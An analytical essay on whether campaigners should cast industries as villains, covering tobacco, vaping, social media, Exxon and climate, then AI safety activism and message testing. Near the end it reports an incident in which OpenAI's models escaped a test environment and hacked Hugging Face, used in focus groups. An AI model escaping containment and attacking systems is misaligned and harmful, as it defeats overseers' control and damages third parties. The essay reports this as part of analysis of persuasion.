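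The magazine was reviewing *Smoke in Their Eyes*, a book about the episode by Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a friend of Myers. Pertschuk thought the movement's leaders, "heroes all", had wasted the opportunity of a lifetime. He quoted Jim Tierney, an adviser to the states, who believed fighting the industry was "as addictive as nicotine itself".

Senator John McCain turned the deal into a bill that was tougher on the companies. It would have cost them $516 billion over 25 years and given them less protection, mainly a $6.5 billion annual cap on damages. His committee approved it by 19 votes to 1, and Time's *McCain's Big Deal* predicted that some version would probably pass the full Senate by the end of May 1998. The companies withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements that called the bill a tax increase.

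During the Senate debate, campaigners lobbied for an amendment to remove the remaining legal protection. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) explain that it passed partly because some senators, mostly Republicans, hoped it would make the bill fail. On 17 June the bill's supporters won 57 votes, three short of the 60 they needed to end the debate. Pertschuk blamed the industry's money for half of the failure, but according to Publishers Weekly he concluded that the "killing blows" had come from the movement's own leaders.

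The opponents had serious reasons for refusing, and Bloch and Daynard, who were among them, list several in their article with Roemer. Campaigners would be giving up lawsuits just as courts were starting to turn against the industry. Other industries that had harmed people might ask Congress for the same protection. A company with a secure business at home might also sell more cigarettes abroad.

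Stanton Glantz, the most prominent opponent, argued in a Multinational Monitor interview, *What's Good for Tabacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), that the industry's money has the most influence in Congress and the least in town councils. He preferred to sue state by state. The early settlements entitled each state to any better terms that a later one obtained, so when Florida got rid of its tobacco billboards, Mississippi's came down too.

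What happened afterwards gives a rough test of who was right.

| Subject | 1997 deal | What followed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Money over 25 years | $368.5 billion | About $246 billion |
| FDA | Authority over cigarettes, but no power to eliminate nicotine for 12 years | No authority until 2009, and still no power to eliminate nicotine |
| Underage smoking | Fines if targets were missed | No fines |
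| Smoking indoors | Limits in most public buildings, but not in bars or most restaurants | State and local laws, many of which cover bars and restaurants |
| Lawsuits | No class actions, and no punitive damages for past conduct | States dropped their claims, but smokers could still sue, alone or together |

Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, made a longer comparison and found that campaigners had since won many of the deal's policies and several that went beyond it, with FDA regulation the main exception. Glantz was evaluating his own work, but the indoor smoking laws support the finding, as does a Florida class action that the deal would have ended. In 2000 a jury in that case awarded the smokers $145 billion. The courts threw out the award, but in 2006 Florida's Supreme Court let thousands of smokers use the jury's findings about the companies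 in their own cases.

The greatest loss from refusing the 1997 deal was 12 years of FDA authority over tobacco. That loss may have been smaller than Pertschuk feared, because the agency moved slowly once it had the power and did not propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025. The lost money might not have gone to health either. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use* (2004) reported that the states were expected to spend 54 per cent of that year's settlement payments on budget shortfalls and 17 per cent on health. But the 1997 deal would have set money aside for federal, state and local tobacco control, whereas the later settlement paid for one national foundation and let the states spend their share as they liked.

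A reasonable campaigner could have taken either side. The belief that the industry was an enemy also did damage, because it made the choice look like a test of loyalty. Glantz told Multinational Monitor that in the long run anything good for public health hurts tobacco companies "and vice versa". If that were true, any deal the companies accepted would have to be bad for public health. But in November 1998 they accepted the Master Settlement Agreement, which reduced smoking by raising prices and still left them profitable. A company and its opponents can both gain from an agreement while somebody else loses or the company's future sales fall.

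Myers's critics had a better complaint about how he acted. Glantz said health groups had agreed in October 1996 not to make a deal with the industry. Myers then joined the talks without telling most of his allies. Shatenstein, reviewing Pertschuk's book in *Smoke in their eyes*, called that secret decision the failing Pertschuk would not face. People can resent a colleague who breaks an agreement without thinking all compromise is treachery.

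The feud probably didn't kill the bill on its own, since the companies advertised against it and the Republican leadership wanted it defeated. But the feud did stop the movement from changing course. By June 1998 the amended bill had FDA authority and no immunity, which was close to what both camps wanted. Glantz conceded that by then the health groups distrusted each other too much to unite behind it.

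### When people distrust the seller's true statements

Nicotine keeps people smoking, but other substances in the smoke cause nearly all of the cancer. Yet when Michael Steinberg and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American doctors in 2018 and 2019, about four in five strongly agreed that nicotine directly contributes to cancer. In England, Sarah Jackson and colleagues found that the share of smokers who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes fell from 44 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2023.

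These mistakes can kill people, because a smoker who thinks vaping is just as dangerous as smoking has little reason to switch. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has found that about 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed, compared with 6 of every 100 who use patches or gum. Nobody knows what forty years of vaping does to people, but e-cigarettes expose users to far fewer poisons than smoking does.

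Campaigns against the companies could contribute to such beliefs. A person who has learned that tobacco companies lie may conclude that everything they say is false, including their claim that products without smoke are less harmful. Some scientific institutions have also stopped dealing with the companies. *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) announced that PLoS Medicine would no longer consider research wholly or partly funded by a tobacco company. This policy protects readers from biased studies, but it would also exclude sound ones.

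But there is little evidence that hostility to the companies caused the mistakes. England's health authorities have encouraged smokers to switch to vaping, and smokers there became more mistaken about vaping anyway. News coverage is a more likely cause. In 2019 and 2020 American hospitals admitted about 2,800 people with lung injuries from vaping, and 68 of them died. Investigators traced most of the cases to vitamin E acetate, an additive in cannabis vapes, but many news reports mentioned only "vaping".

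People also have good historical reasons to distrust the companies' safer products. Many smokers switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting, then inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes to get their usual nicotine. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* notes that in 2006 a judge ordered corrective statements, which had to say that such cigarettes did not significantly reduce harm. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* reports that the companies' scientists, lawyers and executives worked together on what to tell a medical committee assessing less harmful products. The paper could not show that this had changed the committee's report.

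In 2018 Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of Juul, whose e-cigarettes had become popular in American schools. By 2019 more than a quarter of high-school students had vaped in the previous month. Parents had good reason to think the tobacco industry was recruiting children again.

Specialists still disagree about how to weigh those children against adult smokers. In 2021 fifteen past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main scientific society, argued that concern for young people had crowded out attention to how vaping helps adults who can't otherwise quit. Their opponents answer that an addicted teenager may vape for decades and may go on to smoke. Both groups need to know how many smokers switch to vaping and how many teenagers start, and neither figure depends on who owns Juul. Ownership does matter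 for deciding how closely to check the company's research and marketing.

Smokers also became a target. *'If you smoke, you stink.'* (Voigt, 2013) describes a British health service advertisement in which a man walks towards a young woman in a bar, smells smoke on her and leaves in disgust. The advertisement doesn't mention disease. In one study, 38 per cent of American smokers agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes, and in another, smokers said that smoking bans made them feel like "lepers". Ashamed smokers may hide their habit from doctors who could help them quit. Some American employers, and the World Health Organization, have refused to hire smokers, which affects poorer people most because they smoke more.

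Social disapproval appears to reduce smoking. Voigt cites an estimate that if the rest of the United States disapproved of smoking as much as California did, people would smoke 15 per cent less, about the effect of adding $1.17 to the price of a pack. But campaigns that encouraged disapproval shamed smokers, whereas attacks on the industry blame the companies. California's health department said that its advertisements had cast smokers as "victims of the industry rather than villains". Voigt prefers attacks on the industry because they are kinder to smokers.

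### How much power the companies have

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that research did not support this. She wrote that most studies had found small or mixed associations, and that young people who already had problems often went on to use social media more.

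The most quoted figure comes from a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, which found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. That is a correlation of about .06, similar to the one between wellbeing and eating potatoes. The study used surveys of more than 355,000 British and American adolescents. Researchers can analyse the same survey in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they count as measuring wellbeing and what else they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran all the versions they reasonably could.

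Haidt objected that this averaged together boys and girls, and television and Instagram. When he and his colleagues looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of about .15 to .20.

Both figures are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose that half of 1,000 girls use social media heavily and that 200 of the 1,000 are depressed. With a correlation of .06, 112 of the depressed girls would be heavy users and 88 would not. With a correlation of .17, the numbers would be 134 and 66, so heavy users would be about twice as likely to be depressed. Yet even the larger correlation explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in depression, so one side can call it trivial and the other alarming without either getting the arithmetic wrong.

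Neither figure shows what causes what. Experiments can, though most large ones have studied adults. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid thousands of people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and compared them with others who left for only one week. In results released in 2025, people's emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Women under 25 gained more from leaving Instagram, about 0.11.

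A Danish trial with 89 families found a much larger benefit, about half a standard deviation, for children and teenagers who gave up nearly all recreational screens for two weeks. But they gave up games and films as well as social media, and the parents who rated their behaviour knew which group they were in. Orben has since helped set up a trial in Bradford schools that limits social media for pupils aged 12 to 15, which is a much more direct test of social media's effects.

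Haidt's best reply is that such experiments can miss the main harm. A girl who quits Instagram on her own loses touch with friends who still use it. If everybody in her school quit, she might see them more often in person, but a trial that pays scattered individuals to stop can't show this. He may be right, though a harm that shows up only when whole communities quit is harder to prove.

On present evidence, social media probably makes life worse for some teenagers, particularly some girls, but research has not shown that it explains most of the rise in depression. Campaigners can make their case without showing that it does. If an app has 100 million teenage users and makes one in 100 of them depressed, it has harmed a million people, though the effect would barely show up in a study of average wellbeing. Meta's internal research, which recorded complaints from vulnerable users, is more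 consistent with harm to a minority of users than with the claim that phones rewired a generation.

Critics have made stronger claims about elections. In the autumn of 2020, a team of academics and Meta researchers changed what consenting American users saw on Facebook and Instagram for about three months. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. In another experiment, with more than 23,000 Facebook users, the team cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The changes affected what people saw and how long they spent on the platforms, but did not measurably change how polarised they were.

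Meta helped to run these studies, and an outside observer it had paid to watch called the result "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced misinformation, so the ordinary algorithm may be worse than the one in the study. A three-month experiment also can't undo the effects of ten years of use. In a 2025 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, researchers moved posts full of partisan hostility down people's feeds, and within ten days those people's feelings towards the other party had warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. So the order of a feed can influence people, but none of these experiments found anything like control over how they vote.

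The consultancy Cambridge Analytica told clients that it could use psychological profiles to find out what would persuade each voter. Many of its critics believed this claim, and some credited the firm with Donald Trump's victory and with Brexit. Britain's Information Commissioner seized the firm's computers and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used commonly available methods. Its staff had worried that its advertising exaggerated what it could do. The commissioner found no significant involvement by the firm in the Brexit campaign.

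Political advertising rarely works as well as it does in the story of Cambridge Analytica. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections persuaded almost nobody on average. The New Mexico jury found that Facebook had misled people about their privacy, and it did not have to believe that the data Cambridge Analytica took had changed any votes.

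The historian Lee Vinsel calls this mistake "criti-hype". In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he complained that when a company advertises that its product will transform society for the better, critics often accept that it will transform society but call the change a disaster. Neither checks whether the product works. Vinsel's examples included Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism and *The Social Dilemma*, both of which credit the platforms with an impressive ability to steer people.

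Advertisers have reason to question how much online advertising influences people. When economists at eBay switched off its search advertisements for its own name, almost all the visitors who would have clicked on them arrived through ordinary search results instead. eBay had mostly been paying for visits it would have received anyway. A critic who repeats an advertising company's claims about its influence helps the company sell advertising, because that influence is what its customers pay for.

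Vinsel's charge applies less to critics who use internal research than to those who use marketing. A slide about unhappy teenagers that staff wrote for each other wasn't meant to sell anything. When companies tell advertisers that they can change behaviour and tell legislators that they can't, critics are entitled to ask which claim is true, as long as they accept that the companies may have misled the advertisers.

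### If Exxon had told the truth in 1980

Suppose that Exxon's chief executive had announced in 1980 that burning oil would warm the planet, and that the company had never paid for an advertisement saying otherwise. Governments would have learned little, because a 1979 report by the US National Academy of Sciences had already estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C. But opponents of climate policy would have lacked Exxon's money and the respectability it brought, and perhaps more Republicans would have supported action.

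On a generous guess, honesty from Exxon might have made the world about 0.02°C cooler today. The United States released about 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2020. If Exxon's honesty had led to laws that cut this by 30 per cent, the world would have avoided about 51 billion tonnes. Scientists estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Global emissions roughly doubled between 1980 and 2023, and more than half of the increase came from China, mainly from coal, which China was not burning because of advertisements in *The New York Times*.

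This arithmetic leaves out the strongest argument for Exxon's importance, which is that American policy could have made clean technology cheaper for other countries too. Solar power became cheap because governments, particularly Germany's and China's, paid for panels when they were expensive. The cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. If American policy had started that process in 1990, China might have built fewer coal plants because it had a cheaper alternative. The effect could have been many times larger than 0.02°C, or close to zero if Congress had refused to raise energy prices for reasons unrelated to Exxon.

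Some countries have cut emissions without any oil company admitting wrongdoing. France built dozens of nuclear reactors after the 1973 oil crisis to import less oil, and its emissions fell by about a fifth during the 1980s. It had a state-owned electricity company and a government willing to impose the plan on people who objected. A story about Exxon leaves out institutions like these, which determine whether a country that wants clean energy can build it.

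The story of a culprit also leaves out demand. The critic who told Bill McKibben in Resilience that the enemy is "us" was right that oil companies sell to willing customers. But he wrongly concluded in 2012 that people had to use less energy, because cheap batteries did not exist and he thought they could not arrive in time. Demand for petrol turned out to be much easier to change than demand for travel. Battery prices have fallen by more than 80 per cent since then, and drivers who would never have given up their cars are buying electric ones.

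When people accuse campaigners of ignoring consumers' role, campaigners can reasonably reply that companies paid to have consumers blamed. In 1971 Keep America Beautiful, a group that drinks and packaging companies had helped to found, ran a television advertisement in which a man dressed as a Native American sheds a tear over litter. Its slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it." Some of the group's backers were opposing laws that would have made them take back their bottles. In the 2000s BP encouraged people to calculate their "carbon footprint", adapting an idea that academics had developed. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes found in 2021 that ExxonMobil's advertisements tended to discuss climate change in terms of consumers' demand for energy, while its internal documents were more likely to mention fossil fuels as the cause.

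An account that blames no one can be just as selective as one that names a culprit, and someone with money to spend may have chosen what it leaves out. That is a reason to include producers in the account, but it doesn't make demand unimportant, just as Exxon's funding of research didn't make the research false.

### A defence of melodrama

In *Environmental Melodrama* (*Quarterly Journal of Speech*, 2006), Steven Schwarze, a rhetoric scholar at the University of Montana, defended telling environmental disputes as fights between villains and victims. He was answering scholars who thought such stories crude and preferred language that lets everyone admit a mistake. Schwarze agreed that melodrama can oversimplify, but he thought calm, technical language also favours one side when it makes a conflict look like a shared difficulty. He argued that polarising language can show people that one group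 is profiting from another's injury, and can make a moral issue of what officials have treated as a matter of measurement.

Libby, Montana, is a good example of what he had in mind. For decades miners there dug asbestos-contaminated vermiculite, a mineral used in insulation. State inspectors had been warning the mine's managers about the dust since the 1950s. Many workers heard it called "nuisance dust" and carried it home on their clothes, and it made their families ill. Hundreds of people died. The federal government sent an emergency team only in November 1999, after a Seattle newspaper reported the deaths and accused the mine's former owner, W. R. Grace, of having known.

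The neutral term, "nuisance dust", was misleading. A reporter who wrote that Libby faced a complex occupational health challenge would have avoided giving offense, but without informing the miners. Even so, the newspaper's story was enough to bring doctors to Libby, while a criminal conviction required more proof. Prosecutors charged Grace and several of its managers with conspiring to hide the danger, and a jury acquitted them in 2009.

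Schwarze's defence is strongest in places like that, where the people who breathed the dust were not the ones who ran the mine. It also applies fairly well to teenagers on Instagram, who don't own the company's shares. It is weaker for climate change, because the people Exxon misled also bought its petrol, and many of them would have voted against anyone who made it more expensive.

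## The dispute over treating AI developers as the enemy

People who fear AI disagree about whether its developers are on their side. Many of those who think that advanced AI could kill everyone have worked for the companies building it, and some founded those companies. In Libby, the people with damaged lungs and the managers of the mine were clearly on opposite sides.

### From friends to opponents

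In a 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community". Their staff would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety, the effort to stop AI from causing a disaster, really did work like that. One of DeepMind's founders was among the first to take the danger seriously. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against the misuse of AI, and some of its researchers later left to start Anthropic, promising to be more careful still. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, made a similar comparison in a survey quoted by Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He said you might think something was going wrong if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

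Alexander nevertheless advised against attacking the companies. He argued that a shaming campaign would do most damage to the developers that would respond to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful rivals would overtake them. He asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Campaigners would also lose the companies' safety teams and access to new models, and AI researchers might come to see campaigners the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

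Alexander made up the dates in his example, and his argument depends on them. In the example, shaming OpenAI delays the technology by four years but lets someone who cares less about safety build it first. The delay would be worthwhile if four more years of research would solve the problem, but not if OpenAI would be much more careful than Facebook. Alexander conceded that a gap of thirty years could change the answer. His argument also applies mainly to shaming companies one by one, since a law that slowed all of them would not put a domestic rival ahead. He thought such a law was possible but saw China as the biggest obstacle.

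For years most people in AI safety worked inside the companies or quietly advised governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, credits them with some gains, including safety research at the companies, a 2023 order by President Biden that made developers disclose more, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Officials can undo insiders' gains fairly easily if few voters know about them.

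### The case for confrontation

Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, came to AI from environmental policy. PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models. De Simone told Transformer that companies like Exxon had "knowingly lied" about fossil fuels, and that climate campaigners had learned decades ago not to trust industry. He complained that some people in AI safety still saw some AI companies as good and others as bad, when all were in "the same race to the bottom".

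His comparison joins two accusations that need different evidence. The first is that AI developers misled the public, as Exxon did. To prove it, a campaigner would have to compare what the developers knew with what they said. The second is that they are in a race to the bottom, which would endanger people even if every developer were honest. Each company keeps going because it expects the others to, so replacing every chief executive in the industry would not end the race. De Simone's view that no developer is one of the good guys follows from the race and doesn't require anyone to have lied.

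Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argued in 2023 for putting outside pressure on AI companies, and her argument didn't depend on portraying them as villains. She had worked in animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with meat companies while others picket them. For example, the Good Food Institute welcomed an investment in lab-grown meat by Tyson Foods while the Humane League was attacking Tyson online. She argued that companies sign welfare pledges when signing is better for them than what protesters will do if they refuse. Independent testers of AI models had to worry about losing access at the time, but she thought that with enough public anger, AI companies might beg them to examine their models. She also thought that safety researchers who took jobs at AI companies confused the public, because most people don't expect anyone to protect them from a dangerous technology by helping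 to build it.

Others lost faith in negotiation after California's Senate Bill 1047. The 2024 bill covered only very expensive models and would have required their developers to publish safety plans, pay for yearly audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. Several of the largest developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, one activist compared the bill's supporters to Neville Chamberlain and argued that companies that opposed such a mild proposal would oppose any worthwhile one.

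The veto is good evidence that modest demands don't always pass easily. It is weaker evidence that the companies as a group negotiated in bad faith, because they didn't all act alike. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Negotiation did eventually produce a law, but it didn't include the audits.

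The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller went furthest. In 2025 he urged people who fear AI to call the industry's leaders, staff, investors and defenders evil, and to ostracise them. He reasoned, much as William Gamson did, that people attach moral judgements to other people more readily than to competitive races or market failures. A parent who said that somebody was endangering her children but refused to condemn him would not sound as if she believed it. Miller thought many in AI safety held back because the developers were their friends and housemates. He wanted to let those he shamed redeem themselves by quitting and telling the public what they had seen.

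Several people who share Miller's fears objected. One wanted to call the work evil but not the people doing it, because someone branded a bad person has less reason to change gradually. Another pointed out that you can't simply apologise after ostracising somebody by mistake. A safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to shame, said the tactic made him less inclined to talk to its supporters. Miller's plan depends on insiders defecting, so their reactions matter more than they would in a campaign aimed at voters, though he is only one person and people don't always know what will change their minds.

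### What the groups have asked for

Most campaigning against AI developers has been narrower than Miller's proposal.

| Group | Target | Charge | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind | It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments | Publish test results on time and say who did the testing | Sixty British politicians signed a letter of complaint; Google said that it had kept its promises |
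| Stop AI, from 2024 | OpenAI | It is building something likely to kill everyone | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Police arrested protesters who blocked the doors; OpenAI carried on |
| ControlAI, from 2024 | British politicians | Superintelligence threatens national security | Binding rules for the most powerful systems | More than 100 politicians gave their support; the government has not introduced a bill |
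| The Midas Project, 2025 | OpenAI | It was abandoning promises it had made as a non-profit | Keep the non-profit in control and limit investors' profits | Two states let OpenAI restructure, with conditions |

PauseAI and The Midas Project used the method that worked best against ExxonMobil, comparing a company's promises with its conduct. Anyone can check whether Google published a report on the day it released a model. But a company can easily answer such a charge, in Google's case by publishing every report on time, and still build a dangerous system.

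The Midas Project tried the method again in February 2026, when it accused OpenAI of breaking Senate Bill 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety plan required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the plan's wording was ambiguous. The lighter law helped campaigners because a company that breaks its published plan may now also be breaking the law. OpenAI had also used its legal fight with Elon Musk to subpoena The Midas Project, partly to find out who was funding it.

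Stop AI's charge rests on a forecast, which internal company documents can't confirm. ControlAI makes a similar forecast but asks politicians to act on it, and the statement those politicians signed doesn't accuse any company. It also pays popular video makers to explain the danger. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. View counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Hank Green, the presenter who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

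Some protesters have designed their demands around the race between AI developers. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, wanted its chief executive to say that he would stop developing frontier models if the other big developers agreed to do the same. In March 2026 Trazzi organised a protest outside Anthropic's office with a similar demand. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

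A chief executive could meet that demand without falling behind rivals, because the promise takes effect only when they make it too. For the same reason, it might achieve nothing. Its main value would be to test what companies say about each other. A developer that blames the race for its speed should explain why if it won't promise to stop even when everyone else does.

### Leicht's case against a movement

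The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks even well-aimed protests are likely to backfire. He argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge it by whether it gets what it demanded. Changing the demand can feel like betrayal. But nobody yet knows which AI policies will work, and the technology keeps changing. A movement formed to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand.

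Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but campaigners against extinction from AI have no comparable count. Leicht warns that some apparent victories could make things worse. For example, if companies stopped releasing their best models but kept using them internally, protesters might celebrate while the danger grew out of public view.

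Leicht also expects a movement to drift away from its original concern. Few people will march over loss of control, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, data centres or big technology firms, and those people will reasonably want the movement to pursue their concerns. Leicht does not discuss villains as such, but casting AI developers as villains would speed this up, because a slogan like "Stop the tech billionaires" appeals to all these groups while leaving open what the billionaires should be stopped from doing.

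The tobacco campaigners' feud over the 1998 Senate bill partly supports his worry. But their movement still won most of what it wanted over the following decade, which suggests that a movement can be worth having even if it is bad at changing course.

Leicht's argument about appearances is stronger. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks senators listened because the opposition looked genuine, and that they might have ignored the same phone calls if AI safety donors had paid to organise them. Opponents of regulation already trace campaigners' funding. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, told applicants it planned to spend $100,000 a month on online creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of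 the technology. Politicians may discount the views of voters who were persuaded by sponsored videos, even though those voters did change their minds.

Leicht would prefer small groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replied in Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever turns up in an organised group will shape the result. These positions overlap, because Encode's members are organised and do turn up. Leicht and McCoy disagree over whether a group should tell its members that extinction is the main reason for being there.

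Leicht also fears that the public will judge quiet experts by the behaviour of the loudest protesters. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that radicals can help or hurt a movement. Insulate Britain made itself very unpopular by blocking motorways, but her organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees moderates and radicals as clearly separate. He doubts it would happen in AI, where the same few donors fund many of the organisations.

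### From enmity to catastrophe

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on reducing race dynamics between companies and countries, thinks hostile talk can make a disaster more likely. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026), describes three steps by which this could happen.

1. Somebody publicly describes two groups as enemies. If the groups believe it, each becomes more confident that the other wants to destroy it.
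2. Groups that expect this look less hard for a deal that would suit both. They are also more willing to strike, since they see no peaceful way to get what they want.
3. The conflict becomes catastrophic if the groups have powerful AI, or control over it.

Critch objects to enmity, which he defines as conflict in which each side has stopped expecting to find a solution. He doesn't object to fierce argument between people who are still looking for one. He thinks a speaker can encourage enmity between two groups without lying or belonging to either. His example is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the risk of human extinction from AI, which told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him like used toilet paper if they could. Critch thought the post might make soldiers and AI developers less able to work together, regardless of whether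 it helped Yudkowsky's cause.

He had worried about vilification before. His post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) says that safety advocates were so rude to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that they helped make his public comments on AI risk worse. That is possible, but LeCun may also have dismissed the risk more firmly because more people were asking him about it.

Readers of the 2026 post objected that enmity is often one-sided. If a company already treats its critics as enemies, the critics may lose by treating it as a potential friend. The AI companies' backers had by then put more than $100 million into political groups that oppose candidates who favour regulation, so it was plausible that the companies already saw their critics this way. One reader added that hitting back gives the stronger party a new reason to negotiate. Critch agreed that warning people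 about a real enemy can help them, but did not think Yudkowsky's post was doing so.

An example with invented numbers shows how both of them could be right. Suppose a company would gain 10 from a deal on safety rules if its critics kept the deal, and lose 40 if they took its concessions and went on attacking. It should agree only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that they will keep the deal. A campaign that calls the company's managers murderers might cut its confidence from 85 to 75 per cent, which would prevent a deal even though nobody's interests had changed. But if the campaign also made the company lose 20 by refusing, the company should agree if it is more than 40 per cent sure, so 75 per cent would be enough.

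Pressure can make a company negotiate even when hostility makes it trust its critics less. Campaigners do best if they can make it harder for a company to refuse while still being people it could safely make a deal with. The attorneys general who sued Meta managed this, partly because a judge would enforce the agreement. Protesters can't offer that guarantee, which is one reason for them to ask for laws.

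Critch's causal chain is most plausible when applied to governments. An American company that distrusts PauseAI can refuse to meet it, but if American and Chinese officials each become convinced that the other country plans to destroy theirs with AI, both countries will build AI faster, and no court can make them keep an agreement to slow down. However, Critch gives no evidence of how much any post or protest contributes to such beliefs, and says this is hard to judge.

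### Does blaming the companies persuade voters?

Surveys show that people are uneasy about AI. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 Americans about its pace, and 57 per cent said it was moving too fast, while 2 per cent said too slowly. But slightly more were optimistic about its future than pessimistic. To find out whether presenting a villain adds to this unease, researchers would have to show people the same message with and without one.

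*UK Compass*, by the research firm Diffusion, bases its results on 2,774 people from a British survey commissioned from YouGov in December 2025. It advises politicians to build every message from "values, villain, vision", and suggests "a handful of US tech billionaires" as the villain. In one question, 63.5 per cent preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1 per cent preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. The first option won 90 per cent of Green voters and 55 per cent of those who backed the right-wing party Reform UK. This result may interest politicians who want an argument that works on both groups, but the question didn't mention AI, and people could easily want to rein in billionaires and support business too.

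Diffusion also played people five recorded messages about AI. As they listened, they turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each message, and afterwards they gave a considered score.

A message about copyright, which named technology firms led by American billionaires, got the highest considered score, 75.4. Support rose 11.6 points in eight seconds around the words "that's not progress; it's robbery". The lowest considered score, 67.1, went to a message about innovation, the only one of the five that Diffusion says did not follow its recipe. But a call for an independent regulator came second, with 72.7, and its main character was the regulator. A message about long-term risks also had a villain, yet it finished with the lowest score on the dial. The messages differ in subject as well as in blame, so people may have liked the copyright message because they think artists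 should be paid.

When the fifth message accused global corporations of replacing British workers and sending the profits abroad, the dial fell below 50 for some groups. Diffusion interprets this as disapproval of the corporations. But the dial was supposed to measure how persuasive people found the message, so some may have disapproved of the accusation instead.

In the survey's cleanest comparison, "AI technology companies" had a net favourability of minus 24 and "US AI technology companies" had minus 33. British people evidently like an AI company less when they are reminded that it is American. The comparison doesn't measure how much campaigners would gain by accusing the company of wrongdoing.

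Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of US focus groups that summer. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and conservatives now took the danger seriously too.

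The test doesn't establish that an incident persuades people better than a warning, because Engagious had also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The groups were small, and no control group heard the old script in August. The incident also gave people a company to blame, since OpenAI's models had done the hacking, and the effect of that blame can't be separated from the effect of learning that something had really happened. Participants in July had supported all six proposed regulations even though many were not worried about catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners may not need to answer this question.

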